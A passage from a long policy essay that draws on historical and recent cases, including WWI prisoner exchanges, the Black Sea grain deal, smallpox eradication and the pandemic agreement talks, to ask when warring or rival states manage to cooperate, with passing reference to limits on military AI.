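Arms control was also declining before the invasion. Russia suspended its participation in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and the ban on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. In *Nuclear bluffing* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023), the defence analyst Pavel Luzin argues that Russia had little interest in New START because it was retiring old weapons faster than it built new ones. The last figures exchanged under the treaty support him only in part. In September 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, but 1,549 warheads, one short of the maximum. The decline also cannot explain the timing, since the two countries extended the treaty and opened a new dialogue only a year before the war.

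The war therefore caused most of the damage to New START between 2022 and 2023, partly because Moscow had little else to lose. In 1972 Brezhnev had trade and the treaties with West Germany to protect. By 2023 Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so suspending New START put no comparable bargain at risk. Putin was also still trying to win in Ukraine, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 was preparing to leave Afghanistan.

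This fits Podvig's view that nuclear agreements depend on better relations overall. In May 2024 he called it almost certain that no new agreement would be ready when New START expired, because the Kremlin did not believe the West would acknowledge its interests. He was right that there would be no agreement, but it was Washington that left the last offer unanswered.

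## Agreements between armies fighting each other

The United States and Russia were not fighting each other directly while New START was in force. Negotiating is harder during a direct war, because each government is trying to kill the other's soldiers while their delegates talk. Warring governments have still made agreements with each other, mostly about prisoners, food and dangerous places, but they have had much less success agreeing on weapons.

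### Prisoners in the First World War

Between seven and nine million soldiers became prisoners during the First World War, according to *The 1918 Bern Agreements* (2018), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Britain and Germany each held thousands of the other's men, so either could retaliate if the other mistreated prisoners. In 1915 Britain put captured submarine crews in separate confinement because it regarded them as criminals. Germany responded by selecting 39 British officers, some from prominent families, and confining them in the same way. Britain dropped its policy that June.

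British and German delegates met at The Hague in the summer of 1917, hosted by the neutral Dutch. By early July they had a provisional agreement, but a minister told Parliament that it could not take effect until their governments confirmed it (Hansard, 1917). Officers and non-commissioned officers who had been prisoners for 18 months could be interned in the Netherlands instead. The two sides also promised four weeks' notice before any reprisals against prisoners. They discussed escapes at The Hague in 1917 and 1918, and agreed to limit the punishment for a simple attempt to 14 days. British law had allowed up to 12 months in prison, far more than German law did, according to GG Archives' *King George V Letter to British POW's On Their Release in 1918*.

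The transfers began slowly. A minister told Parliament that only 511 British officers and NCOs had reached the Netherlands by 21 January 1918 (Hansard, 1918). Five weeks later the total was 1,478 (Hansard, 1918). On 21 March Germany launched its largest offensive in the west since 1914, mainly against the British. The agreement remained in force, and on 8 May the same minister reported that all 400 eligible British civilians had arrived (Hansard, 1918).

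A second conference at The Hague went further that summer, while German armies were still attacking in France. The home secretary, George Cave, told Parliament on 25 July that the new agreement followed "a long and difficult negotiation" (Hansard). The war ended before the agreement took effect. That spring, with help from the Swiss government and the ICRC, France and Germany had signed their own agreements in Bern on sending prisoners home.

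These deals did little harm to either army, because a released officer was interned in the Netherlands and could not rejoin his regiment. Compliance was also easy to check, since each government knew which of its officers were missing and could count the ones who arrived. If Germany had stopped the transfers, Britain could have stopped its own the next day, and German families would have known to blame their own government.

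This kind of enforcement works less well when one side has many more of the other's people. Early in the war, Germany offered to let all British civilians leave if Britain released all German ones. Britain refused because it had many more Germans than Germany had Britons, according to an official report transcribed in *Repatriation and exchange of civilian prisoners during the First World War*. It offered instead to send home men of military age who promised not to fight, but Germany refused. In October 1914, the two governments did agree to exchange clergy and civilian doctors.

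### The appeal to stop using gas

Germany released chlorine gas near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and its enemies soon used gas too. According to an ICRC history of reprisals, the Germans introduced mustard gas near the same town in July 1917. In February 1918 the ICRC publicly appealed to all the belligerents to stop using gas. In the appeal, *World War I* (1918), it complained that science had only aggravated the suffering of war and extended it to whole populations.

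The Allies responded cautiously at first. On 14 February Lord Robert Cecil, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain would consult its allies. When another member urged him not to let the army stop using gas while the enemy still did, he replied that it was "entirely a military question", according to Hansard. In March the French president, Raymond Poincaré, told the ICRC's leaders in Paris that the Allies were prepared to declare they would stop using gas if the Central Powers did the same.

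The Allies replied formally in May. According to the ICRC's own account, they supported the appeal and even accepted the idea of an agreement, but held the other side responsible for chemical warfare. A French draft had already made this argument by April, when an American diplomat summarised it in *The Minister in Switzerland (Stovall) to the Secretary of State*. According to his summary, the draft said that Germany had introduced gas and that the Allies had been obliged to protect themselves. Germany maintained that France had used gas first, and no agreement followed.

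*Negotiating and Mediating Conduct of War* (2019), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, helps explain why the two sides used their replies to blame each other. Governments still argued about justice and prestige, even though by this stage of the war nobody could pretend that the rules of warfare stood above power politics, which should have made bargaining simpler.

The ICRC was also a less neutral go-between than it appeared. Its acting president, Édouard Naville, and vice-president privately asked President Woodrow Wilson to have the Allies accept its appeal at once, on condition that the Central Powers did so too. They saw "no probability" of the other side consenting, but said the Allies would win "an immense moral victory", according to an American diplomat's telegram from Bern, *The Chargé in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*. The telegram would have given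 Germany good grounds for its suspicions. According to The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament, both alliances questioned the ICRC's motives and the appeal backfired.

Even a neutral mediator would have struggled, because gas mattered to the fighting. In February 1918 Germany was ahead in mustard gas and was weeks away from an offensive that relied heavily on gas shells. The Allies expected to catch up, and the French began firing their own mustard gas in June. An agreement would have taken away the advantage Germany already had and the one the Allies expected to have later.

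Soldiers notice a gas attack, so detecting a violation was not the main difficulty. But an army that resumed gas warfare without warning could have caught troops who had grown careless with their masks. The Trench stresses this fear of one-sided use. Retaliation was also a weak deterrent because both armies were already using gas as they saw fit and had little extra punishment in reserve. Prisoners served as a deposit that each side stood to lose, but neither side had put up a similar deposit against resuming gas warfare.

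### Why armies hardly used gas in the Second World War

All the major powers had poison gas in the Second World War but hardly used it against each other in Europe. Moral scruples do not explain this, because the German government was murdering millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.

The standard explanation is deterrence. Each side expected the other to reply in kind, possibly against cities. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, says that Western strategists continued to consider chemical weapons, but that the Allies would have used them only if the enemy did. The exceptions fit this explanation, since neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate when Italy and Japan used gas against them.

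The political scientist Jeffrey Legro thinks deterrence is only part of the explanation. Before the war, governments had agreed to limit gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Germany and Britain could retaliate with all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro attributes the difference to the organisational cultures of military bureaucracies, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's navy wanted to sink merchant ships, and the Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. Neither side's army was keen on gas, which slowed an advance and gave soldiers more equipment to carry.

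Legro chose wartime decisions as "least likely" cases for a cultural explanation, since survival ought to override habit (*Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*). *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* applies the same idea to limits that break down without anyone intending it.

The two explanations are hard to separate, since an army might neglect gas in its doctrine because it expects the enemy to cancel out any benefit. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), Legro notes that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Germany also had too few raw materials, lacked deliverable stocks of many of the newest agents at the start, and was succeeding with conventional attacks. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas.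 They advised against it, partly because Germany would do the same to Britain. This fits Legro's explanation, since soldiers restrained a civilian, but their concern about retaliation also fits deterrence.

The threat of retaliation therefore seems to have been necessary for restraint, but it was not enough, since it did not prevent the bombing of cities.

Very little of this restraint involved negotiation. In September 1939 Britain and Germany assured each other through Swiss diplomats that they would observe the 1925 Geneva Protocol as long as the other side did. After that the restraint was tacit. Each side watched the other and issued public threats. In 1942, for example, Churchill threatened gas attacks on Germany if it used gas against the Soviet Union. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombers hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard bombs. The gas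 killed more than 80 people, but neither side treated the disaster as a reason to start using gas.

Because the restraint was tacit, the warring countries didn't have to argue over wording or blame, but it covered only the use of gas. They all kept producing gas, because their threats to retaliate depended on having it. Germany even developed nerve agents, which the Allies knew almost nothing about, and refrained from using them partly because its experts wrongly believed the Allies had them too. The case is therefore better evidence that countries at war can limit their use of military AI than that they can limit the building of frontier models.

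### The Black Sea grain deal

Russia's invasion in February 2022 halted commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Ukraine needed the income from its grain, and importing countries needed the food. Russia wanted to sell its own grain and fertiliser and did not want poorer countries to blame it for high prices.

On 22 July 2022, Ukraine and Russia signed matching documents in Istanbul. Each signed a separate one with Turkey and the United Nations, so neither had to sign anything with its enemy. Ukraine insisted that its obligations were to Turkey and the UN, not to Russia. In a separate memorandum, the UN promised to help Russia export food and fertiliser.

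Russia agreed to let merchant ships through to three Ukrainian ports and not to attack them or the port facilities they used. Ukraine guided the ships through its own defensive minefields and accepted Russian inspectors on vessels bound for its harbours. The Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul ran the scheme with staff from Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the UN (UN News, *One year of the Black Sea Initiative*, 2023). Joint teams boarded ships near Istanbul. Russia was mainly concerned that ships might carry weapons into Ukraine, so the teams searched them on the way in as well as out.

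Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa on 23 July, one day after the signing. Moscow first told Turkey that it had nothing to do with the strike, then said it had hit military targets. Ukraine went ahead anyway, and the Joint Coordination Centre opened on 27 July. Its *progress report* lists 36 ship movements authorised by 15 August, 21 of them outbound.

On 29 October, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, Russia suspended its participation. Turkey, the UN and Ukraine kept the ships moving without it. Russia could then either rejoin or fire on ships that Turkey and the UN were openly supporting. It rejoined on 2 November, saying that Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the corridor for military purposes.

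Russia found a quieter way to apply pressure. Each ship needed the approval of all the parties, so Russia could slow the traffic without leaving the deal. Figures published by Interfax (2023) show how far it fell:

| Month | Inspections of inbound ships | Ships leaving Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 186 | 178 |
| April 2023 | 54 | 64 |
| May 2023 | 40 | 33 |
| June 2023 | 22 | 38 |

Monthly exports under the Black Sea Initiative fell from a peak of 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million in May 2023. Russia had limited the deal's renewal to 60 days in March, according to Aboissa's *Black Sea Initiative completes one year in search of renewal*. The United Nations (2023) reported that by mid-July, 29 applications were waiting and the parties had approved no new ships since 27 June. The corridor had carried 32.8 million tonnes in 1,003 voyages by then.

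Russia let the deal lapse on 17 July 2023. It complained that the promises about its own exports had not been kept, and it wanted its state agricultural bank reconnected to the SWIFT payments network. The complaint had some basis, since Western sanctions did not target food but made banks and insurers wary of handling it. No ammonia, a fertiliser ingredient that the deal also covered, had left the ports. Russia also lost less by leaving than it might have in 2022, when food prices were much higher.

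Russia then bombed Ukraine's ports and grain stores. Ukraine drove Russian warships away from the western part of the sea and opened its own route along the coast there, and by the end of 2023 it was exporting at least as much as at the grain deal's peak. The agreement had kept grain moving for a year when Ukraine could not yet protect the ships itself.

### Prisoner exchanges since 2022

Prisoner exchanges have lasted much longer than the grain deal. On 26 June 2026 Russia and Ukraine each handed over 160 prisoners in a swap mediated by the United Arab Emirates, their 76th since 2022, according to IANS's *Russia, Ukraine Swap 160 Prisoners Each* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia, Ukraine exchange 160 captured soldiers each* (2026) calls exchanges of prisoners and soldiers' remains one of the few areas in which the two governments cooperate. In October President Volodymyr Zelensky announced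 that another 270 people had come home, including nine civilians.

In the largest exchange, dividing the deal into roughly equal parts kept the gain from cheating smaller than the loss. In May 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to swap 1,000 people each, and did it over three days in groups of 390, 307 and 303. If one government had accepted the second group and sent nobody back, it would have kept 307 captives but given up the return of 303 of its own people the next day, and probably every exchange since.

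Prisoner swaps do little to build trust on other subjects. Russia and Ukraine had completed dozens of them by the time they met in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, but they remained far apart on the terms of peace (Hatoum, 2026, *Russia and Ukraine agree to a large prisoner exchange*). Those talks were their first negotiations in nine months (Rouhana, 2026, *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap*).

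### Truces over energy and a nuclear plant

Russia bombs Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine strikes Russian oil refineries. Donald Trump has announced a halt to such attacks four times.

| Announcement | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A 30-day halt to strikes on energy sites | Each side accused the other of breaking it |
| January 2026 | A pause by Russia until 1 February | A huge Russian barrage followed within days |
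| 14 September 2026 | A mutual promise not to hit energy sites | Nothing came of it |
| 11 October 2026 | An "energy ceasefire" with immediate effect | Ukraine reported new strikes within a day |

The 2025 halt came out of a phone call between Trump and Vladimir Putin. LB.ua's *What was agreed in Riyadh* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian energy expert who counted dozens of Russian attacks and concluded that the truce "did not take place". Ukraine's general staff said it had stopped hitting refineries. Russia accused Ukraine of violations from the start but, according to LB.ua, offered no evidence.

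The pause in January 2026 was hard to tell from ordinary warfare. PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* points out that Russia usually followed a massive attack with five or six days of lighter ones, about as long as the pause lasted. According to Denysenko's *Can Putin break the energy truce?* (2026), Russia attacked logistics instead of energy sites on the night of 29 January, and Zelensky stressed that Kyiv and Moscow had no direct agreement. On 2 February Trump told reporters that Putin had agreed to hold back. Hours later, according to FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks* (2026), Russia's largest barrage of the year so far caused mass blackouts.

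In September, Zelensky said Ukraine would stop its strikes only if its partners secured a "genuine" Russian commitment (Meduza, *Trump claims Moscow and Kyiv agreed to an energy ceasefire*, 2026). Trump's October announcement of an energy ceasefire gave no terms beyond the start time and the instruction "Do not break it!" (Kullab, *Kyiv says Russian strikes on energy facilities continue despite Trump's 'energy ceasefire'*, 2026). The next day, the Kremlin was still describing talks as ongoing (The Moscow Times, *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing*, 2026).

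Vague terms are one reason for these failures. *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Atalan, 2026) proposes a short list of protected sites, independent satellite checks, and graduated responses to violations. The larger obstacle is that energy strikes affect the war. Critics of the 2025 halt argued that it would protect Russia's war economy from Ukrainian attacks (Atlantic Council, *Trump's energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin's war machine*). Ukraine also needs a halt most in winter, when Russia gains most from breaking it.

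A ceasefire at sea, which Washington announced in March 2025, did not get even that far. Russia made it conditional on sanctions relief, and it never took effect. An Atlantic Council analyst saw no disadvantage for the Kremlin in such a truce, because Ukrainian naval drones had already driven Russia's fleet out of Crimea.

Smaller truces around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant have worked better. Russia occupies the plant, which needs outside electricity to run its safety systems. On 25 November 2026 it lost its last power line and fell back on diesel generators, the 28th time the war had cut the plant off. On 5 December the two armies stopped fighting locally so the line could be repaired. According to Hyatt (2026), in *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*, this was the ninth such truce arranged by the International Atomic Energy Agency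 (IAEA). IAEA staff at the plant were hearing military activity every day, and drones had killed workers there in October and November.

### Reciprocity, scope and go-betweens

The agreements that worked let each side respond to cheating quickly and in kind. A government that received no prisoners could send none back. Russia could hold up ships as soon as it was dissatisfied, which made the grain deal safe for it to join but also easy for it to bring to a halt. The energy truces were reciprocal in principle, but each government was retaliating for so much else that neither could easily tell a reprisal from an ordinary attack.

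The agreements were also narrow enough that neither army had to give up a way of winning. The grain deal came closest to requiring that, because exports helped pay for Ukraine's defence, and it was the only one that either side ended. Wider truces have a poor record. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* finds that most ceasefires have minor failures within ten days, and that larger failures tend to come after 65 to 193 days. Outside monitors usually reduce large-scale violence but not small clashes.

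Go-betweens helped most when they did a practical job. The Dutch guarded interned officers, Turkey and the UN searched ships, and the IAEA keeps experts at the reactor. Go-betweens helped less when they mainly asked the belligerents to stop, as the ICRC did in 1918 and Trump did in 2026. Restraint on gas in the Second World War needed almost no mediation, but nobody had to give up a weapon they were already using.

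## Vaccines, ceasefires and pandemic agreements

Because epidemics spread across front lines, enemies might cooperate against disease more readily than they limit their weapons. People make the same argument about other dangers that threaten every country, such as losing control of AI. Enemies have a good record of cooperating on vaccines. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on them for decades while arming opposite sides in proxy wars, and several armies have stopped fighting for a few days so that health workers could vaccinate children. Governments have done much worse at agreeing on rules for pandemics.

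### Polio vaccine in the 1950s

In 1956, the year Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, the American and Soviet governments let their virologists visit each other. Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev went to Albert Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, watched by a suspected KGB officer, and Sabin then went to Moscow (Hotez 2017, *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*). Sabin needed a large unprotected population to test his new oral polio vaccine, and many American children were already getting a rival vaccine by injection. The Soviet Union had such a population, and its polio outbreaks were getting worse.

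Within two years Sabin had shipped his virus strains to the Soviet Union on dry ice, and Chumakov's laboratory made vaccine from them. The Soviet health minister obstructed large trials, so Chumakov appealed directly to the Kremlin. Soviet doctors tested the vaccine on 10 million children and eventually on 100 million people under 20, according to Hotez's earlier *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2014). A representative of the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that the trials were safe and the vaccine worked. The United States licensed it soon afterwards, and neither country had given up anything its armed forces wanted.

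### Eradicating smallpox

In May 1958 the Soviet Union returned to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, after about a decade away. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox, which was killing about two million people a year, and offered 25 million doses of vaccine annually. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from neighbouring countries.

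The Assembly approved the plan the following year, but the American delegation stayed silent, as Manela describes in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. The United States was backing a WHO campaign against malaria and thought the Soviet Union should join that instead. For several years the smallpox programme had five staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

President Lyndon Johnson reversed the American position in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, and the war in Vietnam was damaging the country's reputation in the developing world. Manela argues that smallpox eradication gave Johnson a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States believed in international cooperation. The war therefore helped to bring about a joint project with the Soviet Union, which was backing North Vietnam.

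Both superpowers supported smallpox eradication by 1966, but the vote was still close. The Assembly debated a ten-year plan for three days and passed it with 60 votes, two more than it needed, according to Henderson and Klepac (2013) in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*. Many countries doubted that eradication was possible, and others did not want to pay for it. Britain proposed a spending limit of $1 million, less than half of what WHO wanted for each year, according to Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) in *Re-assessing the Foundations*.

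The intensified programme began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history that Henderson co-wrote, puts international spending up to 1979 at about $98 million. WHO's regular budget supplied $34 million of this, the United States $25 million, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million.

These figures understate the Soviet contribution, which was mostly vaccine. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses from 1958 to 1979, compared with about 190 million from the United States. The accounts valued most vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to make a thousand doses. At that cost, the Soviet doses would have been worth $42 million to $56 million, though some were donated before 1967.

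Both countries also saved money. The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to control smallpox at home, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, so its whole contribution equaled about two years of that spending.

The Soviet government at first objected to an American director because the programme had been its idea. A year later, the head of its delegation told Henderson that "we have checked you out" and promised full support. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be ineffective, Henderson worked with Soviet officials to fix the problem without embarrassing them publicly. CSIS finds that politicians on both sides mostly left the health experts alone.

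Smallpox eradication work continued through the Nigerian civil war of 1967–70, the war over Bangladesh's independence in 1971 and the fighting in the Horn of Africa. Health workers found the last natural case in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977, while Somalia was at war with Soviet-armed Ethiopia. A commission certified eradication in December 1979, the month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the World Health Assembly celebrated it the following May.

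American money and Soviet vaccine would have achieved little without the governments of the infected countries. Bhattacharya and Campani criticise histories that begin with American involvement. They point out that India ran pilot projects in every state in 1960 and 1961, and that Peru and Venezuela had eliminated the disease in the 1950s. People from 73 countries worked on the global programme.

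### Truces for vaccination

The smallpox campaign worked around wars, but UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, helped to pause one in El Salvador. The United States was arming the Salvadoran government against left-wing guerrillas, who had help from Cuba and Nicaragua. On three Sundays in 1985 (3 February, 3 March and 21 April), both sides held their fire so that parents could have their children immunised against six diseases, including polio and measles.

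The archbishop of San Salvador, Arturo Rivera y Damas, mediated between the government and the guerrillas. ICRC's *El Salvador* reproduces a UNICEF account in which President José Napoleón Duarte ordered his troops not to open fire after the archbishop assured him that the guerrillas would also hold their fire. Neither side formally declared a truce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), which put the number of children in the vaccination programme at 400,000. Some guerrillas gave the vaccines themselves (*The path towards polio eradication over 40 years*).

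The truces became a yearly event. In 1988 health workers vaccinated about 200,000 children and 30,000 pregnant women. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that both sides had traditionally respected the truce. The truces did not bring peace any closer. Duarte had asked on the radio in 1985, "why can't we stop the war?", but the war continued until 1992.

The 1995 ceasefire in Sudan lasted much longer, almost six months. Jimmy Carter, the former American president, persuaded the government and the southern rebels to stop fighting for two months from late March so health workers could tackle guinea worm, a parasite people catch by drinking contaminated water. The parties later extended the truce. Health workers reached about 2,000 infected villages, handed out more than 200,000 cloth water filters and vaccinated tens of thousands of children.

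Each side accused the other of violations, which is unsurprising because an army can use a six-month ceasefire to regroup but gains very little from a one-day pause. The war resumed and lasted until 2005. In 2013, Henderson and Klepac still described civil disorder as a major obstacle to eradicating guinea worm.

Health agencies have used shorter truces for polio vaccination in many other wars, including in Angola, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Approaches to Vaccination Among Populations in Areas of Conflict*). In 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan led the negotiations for a campaign in Congo aimed at about 10 million children.

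### The Gaza polio pauses

Laboratories confirmed poliovirus in Gaza's sewage on 16 July 2024, nine months into the war between Israel and Hamas. A month later Gaza's health ministry reported that polio had paralysed a ten-month-old child, the first such case there in 25 years. WHO and UNICEF asked for seven-day pauses in the fighting to give two rounds of vaccine to more than 640,000 children under ten.

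They got a smaller agreement, which WHO announced on 29 August. Fighting would stop from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. for three days in central Gaza, then in the south, then in the north. WHO had negotiated with the Israeli military's office for civilian affairs in Gaza, while UN officials and other intermediaries spoke to Hamas. Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues (*Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts*, 2025) think American pressure was probably decisive, because Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly raised the pauses with Israeli officials in person.

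The campaign reached more than 550,000 children. Both sides largely kept to the pauses in September. The second round, in October and November, was harder because Israel had begun a new offensive in the north. WHO had to postpone vaccination there and then limit it to Gaza City, which left out thousands of children in the towns outside it. On 2 November a strike hit a clinic in the city during a pause and injured six people, four of them children. Israel denied responsibility.

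Israel was refusing a general ceasefire until Hamas released its hostages, but it did not apply that condition to the vaccinations. This is an example of compartmentalisation during a direct war. Israel also had its own reasons to want the campaign to succeed, since at least 175,000 Israeli children had no polio vaccination and the army was offering the vaccine to soldiers returning from Gaza.

### COVID-19 and the Security Council

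On 23 March 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a ceasefire in every war so that the world could fight COVID-19. By early April warring parties in about a dozen countries had expressed support. The Security Council took 100 days to back the appeal.

The main obstacle was a quarrel between the United States and China, which were not at war with each other. President Donald Trump called COVID-19 the "Chinese virus" and accused WHO of helping China cover up the outbreak. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. China wanted the resolution to mention WHO, and the United States refused. In May it also rejected a compromise that referred only to the UN's "specialized health agencies".

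Resolution 2532 finally passed unanimously on 1 July, with no mention of WHO. It demanded an end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, except in operations against Islamic State and al-Qaeda. By then several of the spring's ceasefires had already lapsed. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, cited the resolution when it offered the government a 90-day truce, but the government refused. Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh 88 days after the vote.

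Passing the resolution earlier might not have achieved much more. It specified no place, no remedy and no date when fighting could resume, and nobody was ready to deliver a vaccine at the front. A commander who obeyed it would have halted operations for three months for a benefit that was hard to see.

The dispute over the virus's origin outlasted the ceasefire effort. A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but did not get the raw data it wanted on the first patients. That July, China rejected a plan for further work, including audits of laboratories in the city. WHO's expert advisers reported in June 2025 that they still lacked the information to rule out a laboratory accident.

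### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic treaty on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The talks continued during the war, but negotiators missed a deadline in 2024, mainly because richer and poorer countries disagreed about who should get vaccines and on what terms.

On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Israel and Iran. The United States was absent because Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January and told officials to stop negotiating. The full Assembly adopted the agreement the next day, and WHO describes it as legally binding.

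But no country can sign the pandemic agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The main text already sets a target of 20% of participating manufacturers' production for WHO to distribute during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

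The annex was due in May 2026, but on 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly extended the talks. In June, an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help finish the work. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates in September were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. The mood was calm, and some delegations saw no reason to rush.

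Others were more worried, and one of the agreement's architects warned about delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leaders of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The negotiators' meeting that month also ended without a finished text, and they now aim to have one for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

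None of these delays had much to do with the fighting in Ukraine or the Middle East. Countries at war kept negotiating, and none voted against the text, though some abstained. The United States withdrew from WHO even though it is not at war with the other leading members. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, so the annex will not bind the country with the largest pharmaceutical industry even if the rest agree on it.

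### Does a shared threat produce cooperation?

The size of a threat does not reliably predict whether rivals will cooperate against it. Smallpox was as deadly in 1958, when American delegates ignored the Soviet proposal, as in 1965, when Johnson adopted it. COVID-19 killed far more Americans than smallpox had in living memory, but it worsened relations with China.

Gaza is a closer comparison because the same enemies faced two related health problems, polio and unsafe water, in the same war. Fighting had cut the supply of safe water by about 95%, and dirty water spreads polio and other diseases across borders. As Sabahelzain and colleagues point out, a shared interest in health should apply to water as well as to vaccines. But efforts to negotiate a truce around water stalled. Polio vaccine for children was of no use to either army, whereas Israel controlled pipelines that supplied much of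 Gaza's drinking water and could use them to put pressure on Hamas, and Israeli officials argued that supplies would also help fighters.

Cooperating against smallpox did not stop the Soviet Union from developing the disease as a weapon. It did so while donating vaccine, and continued after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the 1970s Zhdanov himself headed a scientific council that advised the weapons programme. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet Union could cooperate generously on public health because that cooperation did not require it to give up anything military.

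Vaccination also brings benefits that a government can count. Duarte could announce how many children his country had immunised, and the United States could stop vaccinating its own population once smallpox was gone. By contrast, a country that follows pandemic rules may suffer immediate harm, while the benefit comes years later or goes mainly to others. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and dozens of countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A promise of vaccines in exchange for samples is meant to compensate countries for such harm, but governments then have to agree on the terms of the exchange.

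Pandemic rules can also require a government to let outsiders inspect the places it least wants them to see. Smallpox eradication was intrusive too, with some 130,000 health workers in India searching villages and eventually every house. But the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had the disease, so they could support these searches without opening their own secret laboratories. Covid-19 investigators wanted access to laboratories in Wuhan, and their findings might have shown that China, now one of the two rival powers, had caused the pandemic.

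## Chemical disarmament in Syria and nuclear talks with Iran

China could keep investigators out of Wuhan's laboratories at little risk because no country was threatening to attack it. Syria in 2013 and Iran since 2025 had to decide whether to admit inspectors while stronger countries threatened to attack them, and Iran was attacked while it was deciding. Syria handed over most of its chemical weapons within a year. Iran and the United States have negotiated on and off since April 2025, but as of December 2026 they have no nuclear agreement, and inspectors know less about Iran's uranium than they did when the talks began.

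### From Ghouta to Geneva

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus held by rebels fighting President Bashar al-Assad. The US government counted 1,429 dead, while other estimates put the toll at several hundred. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and he now prepared to strike Syria. But the British Parliament voted against joining him, and Congress seemed unlikely to give him the approval he asked for.

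On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an American strike. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Russia, Assad's main arms supplier, took up the idea within hours. Obama and Vladimir Putin had discussed something similar at a summit a few days before. Kerry and his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, 24 days after the chemical attack. That month, CIA weapons began to reach the rebels.

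The United States and Russia were fighting a proxy war in Syria, but neither had to give up any of its own weapons. Obama gave up a strike that Congress might not have authorized anyway, and Putin kept his ally in power. Assad gave up the most, by joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons and surrendering an arsenal that Syria had built mainly to deter Israel. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously on 27 September, but punishing Syria for breaking it would have required a second resolution, which Russia could veto.

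### Moving the chemicals through a war

Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, with about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 1,230 empty munitions. Many of the chemicals were ingredients that Syrian forces would have mixed shortly before use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, arrived on 1 October. By the end of the month they had visited 21 of the sites and watched Syrian crews wreck the production equipment. Fighting kept the inspectors away from the other two sites, but at one of them Syrian staff filmed the equipment with sealed cameras that recorded their own location.

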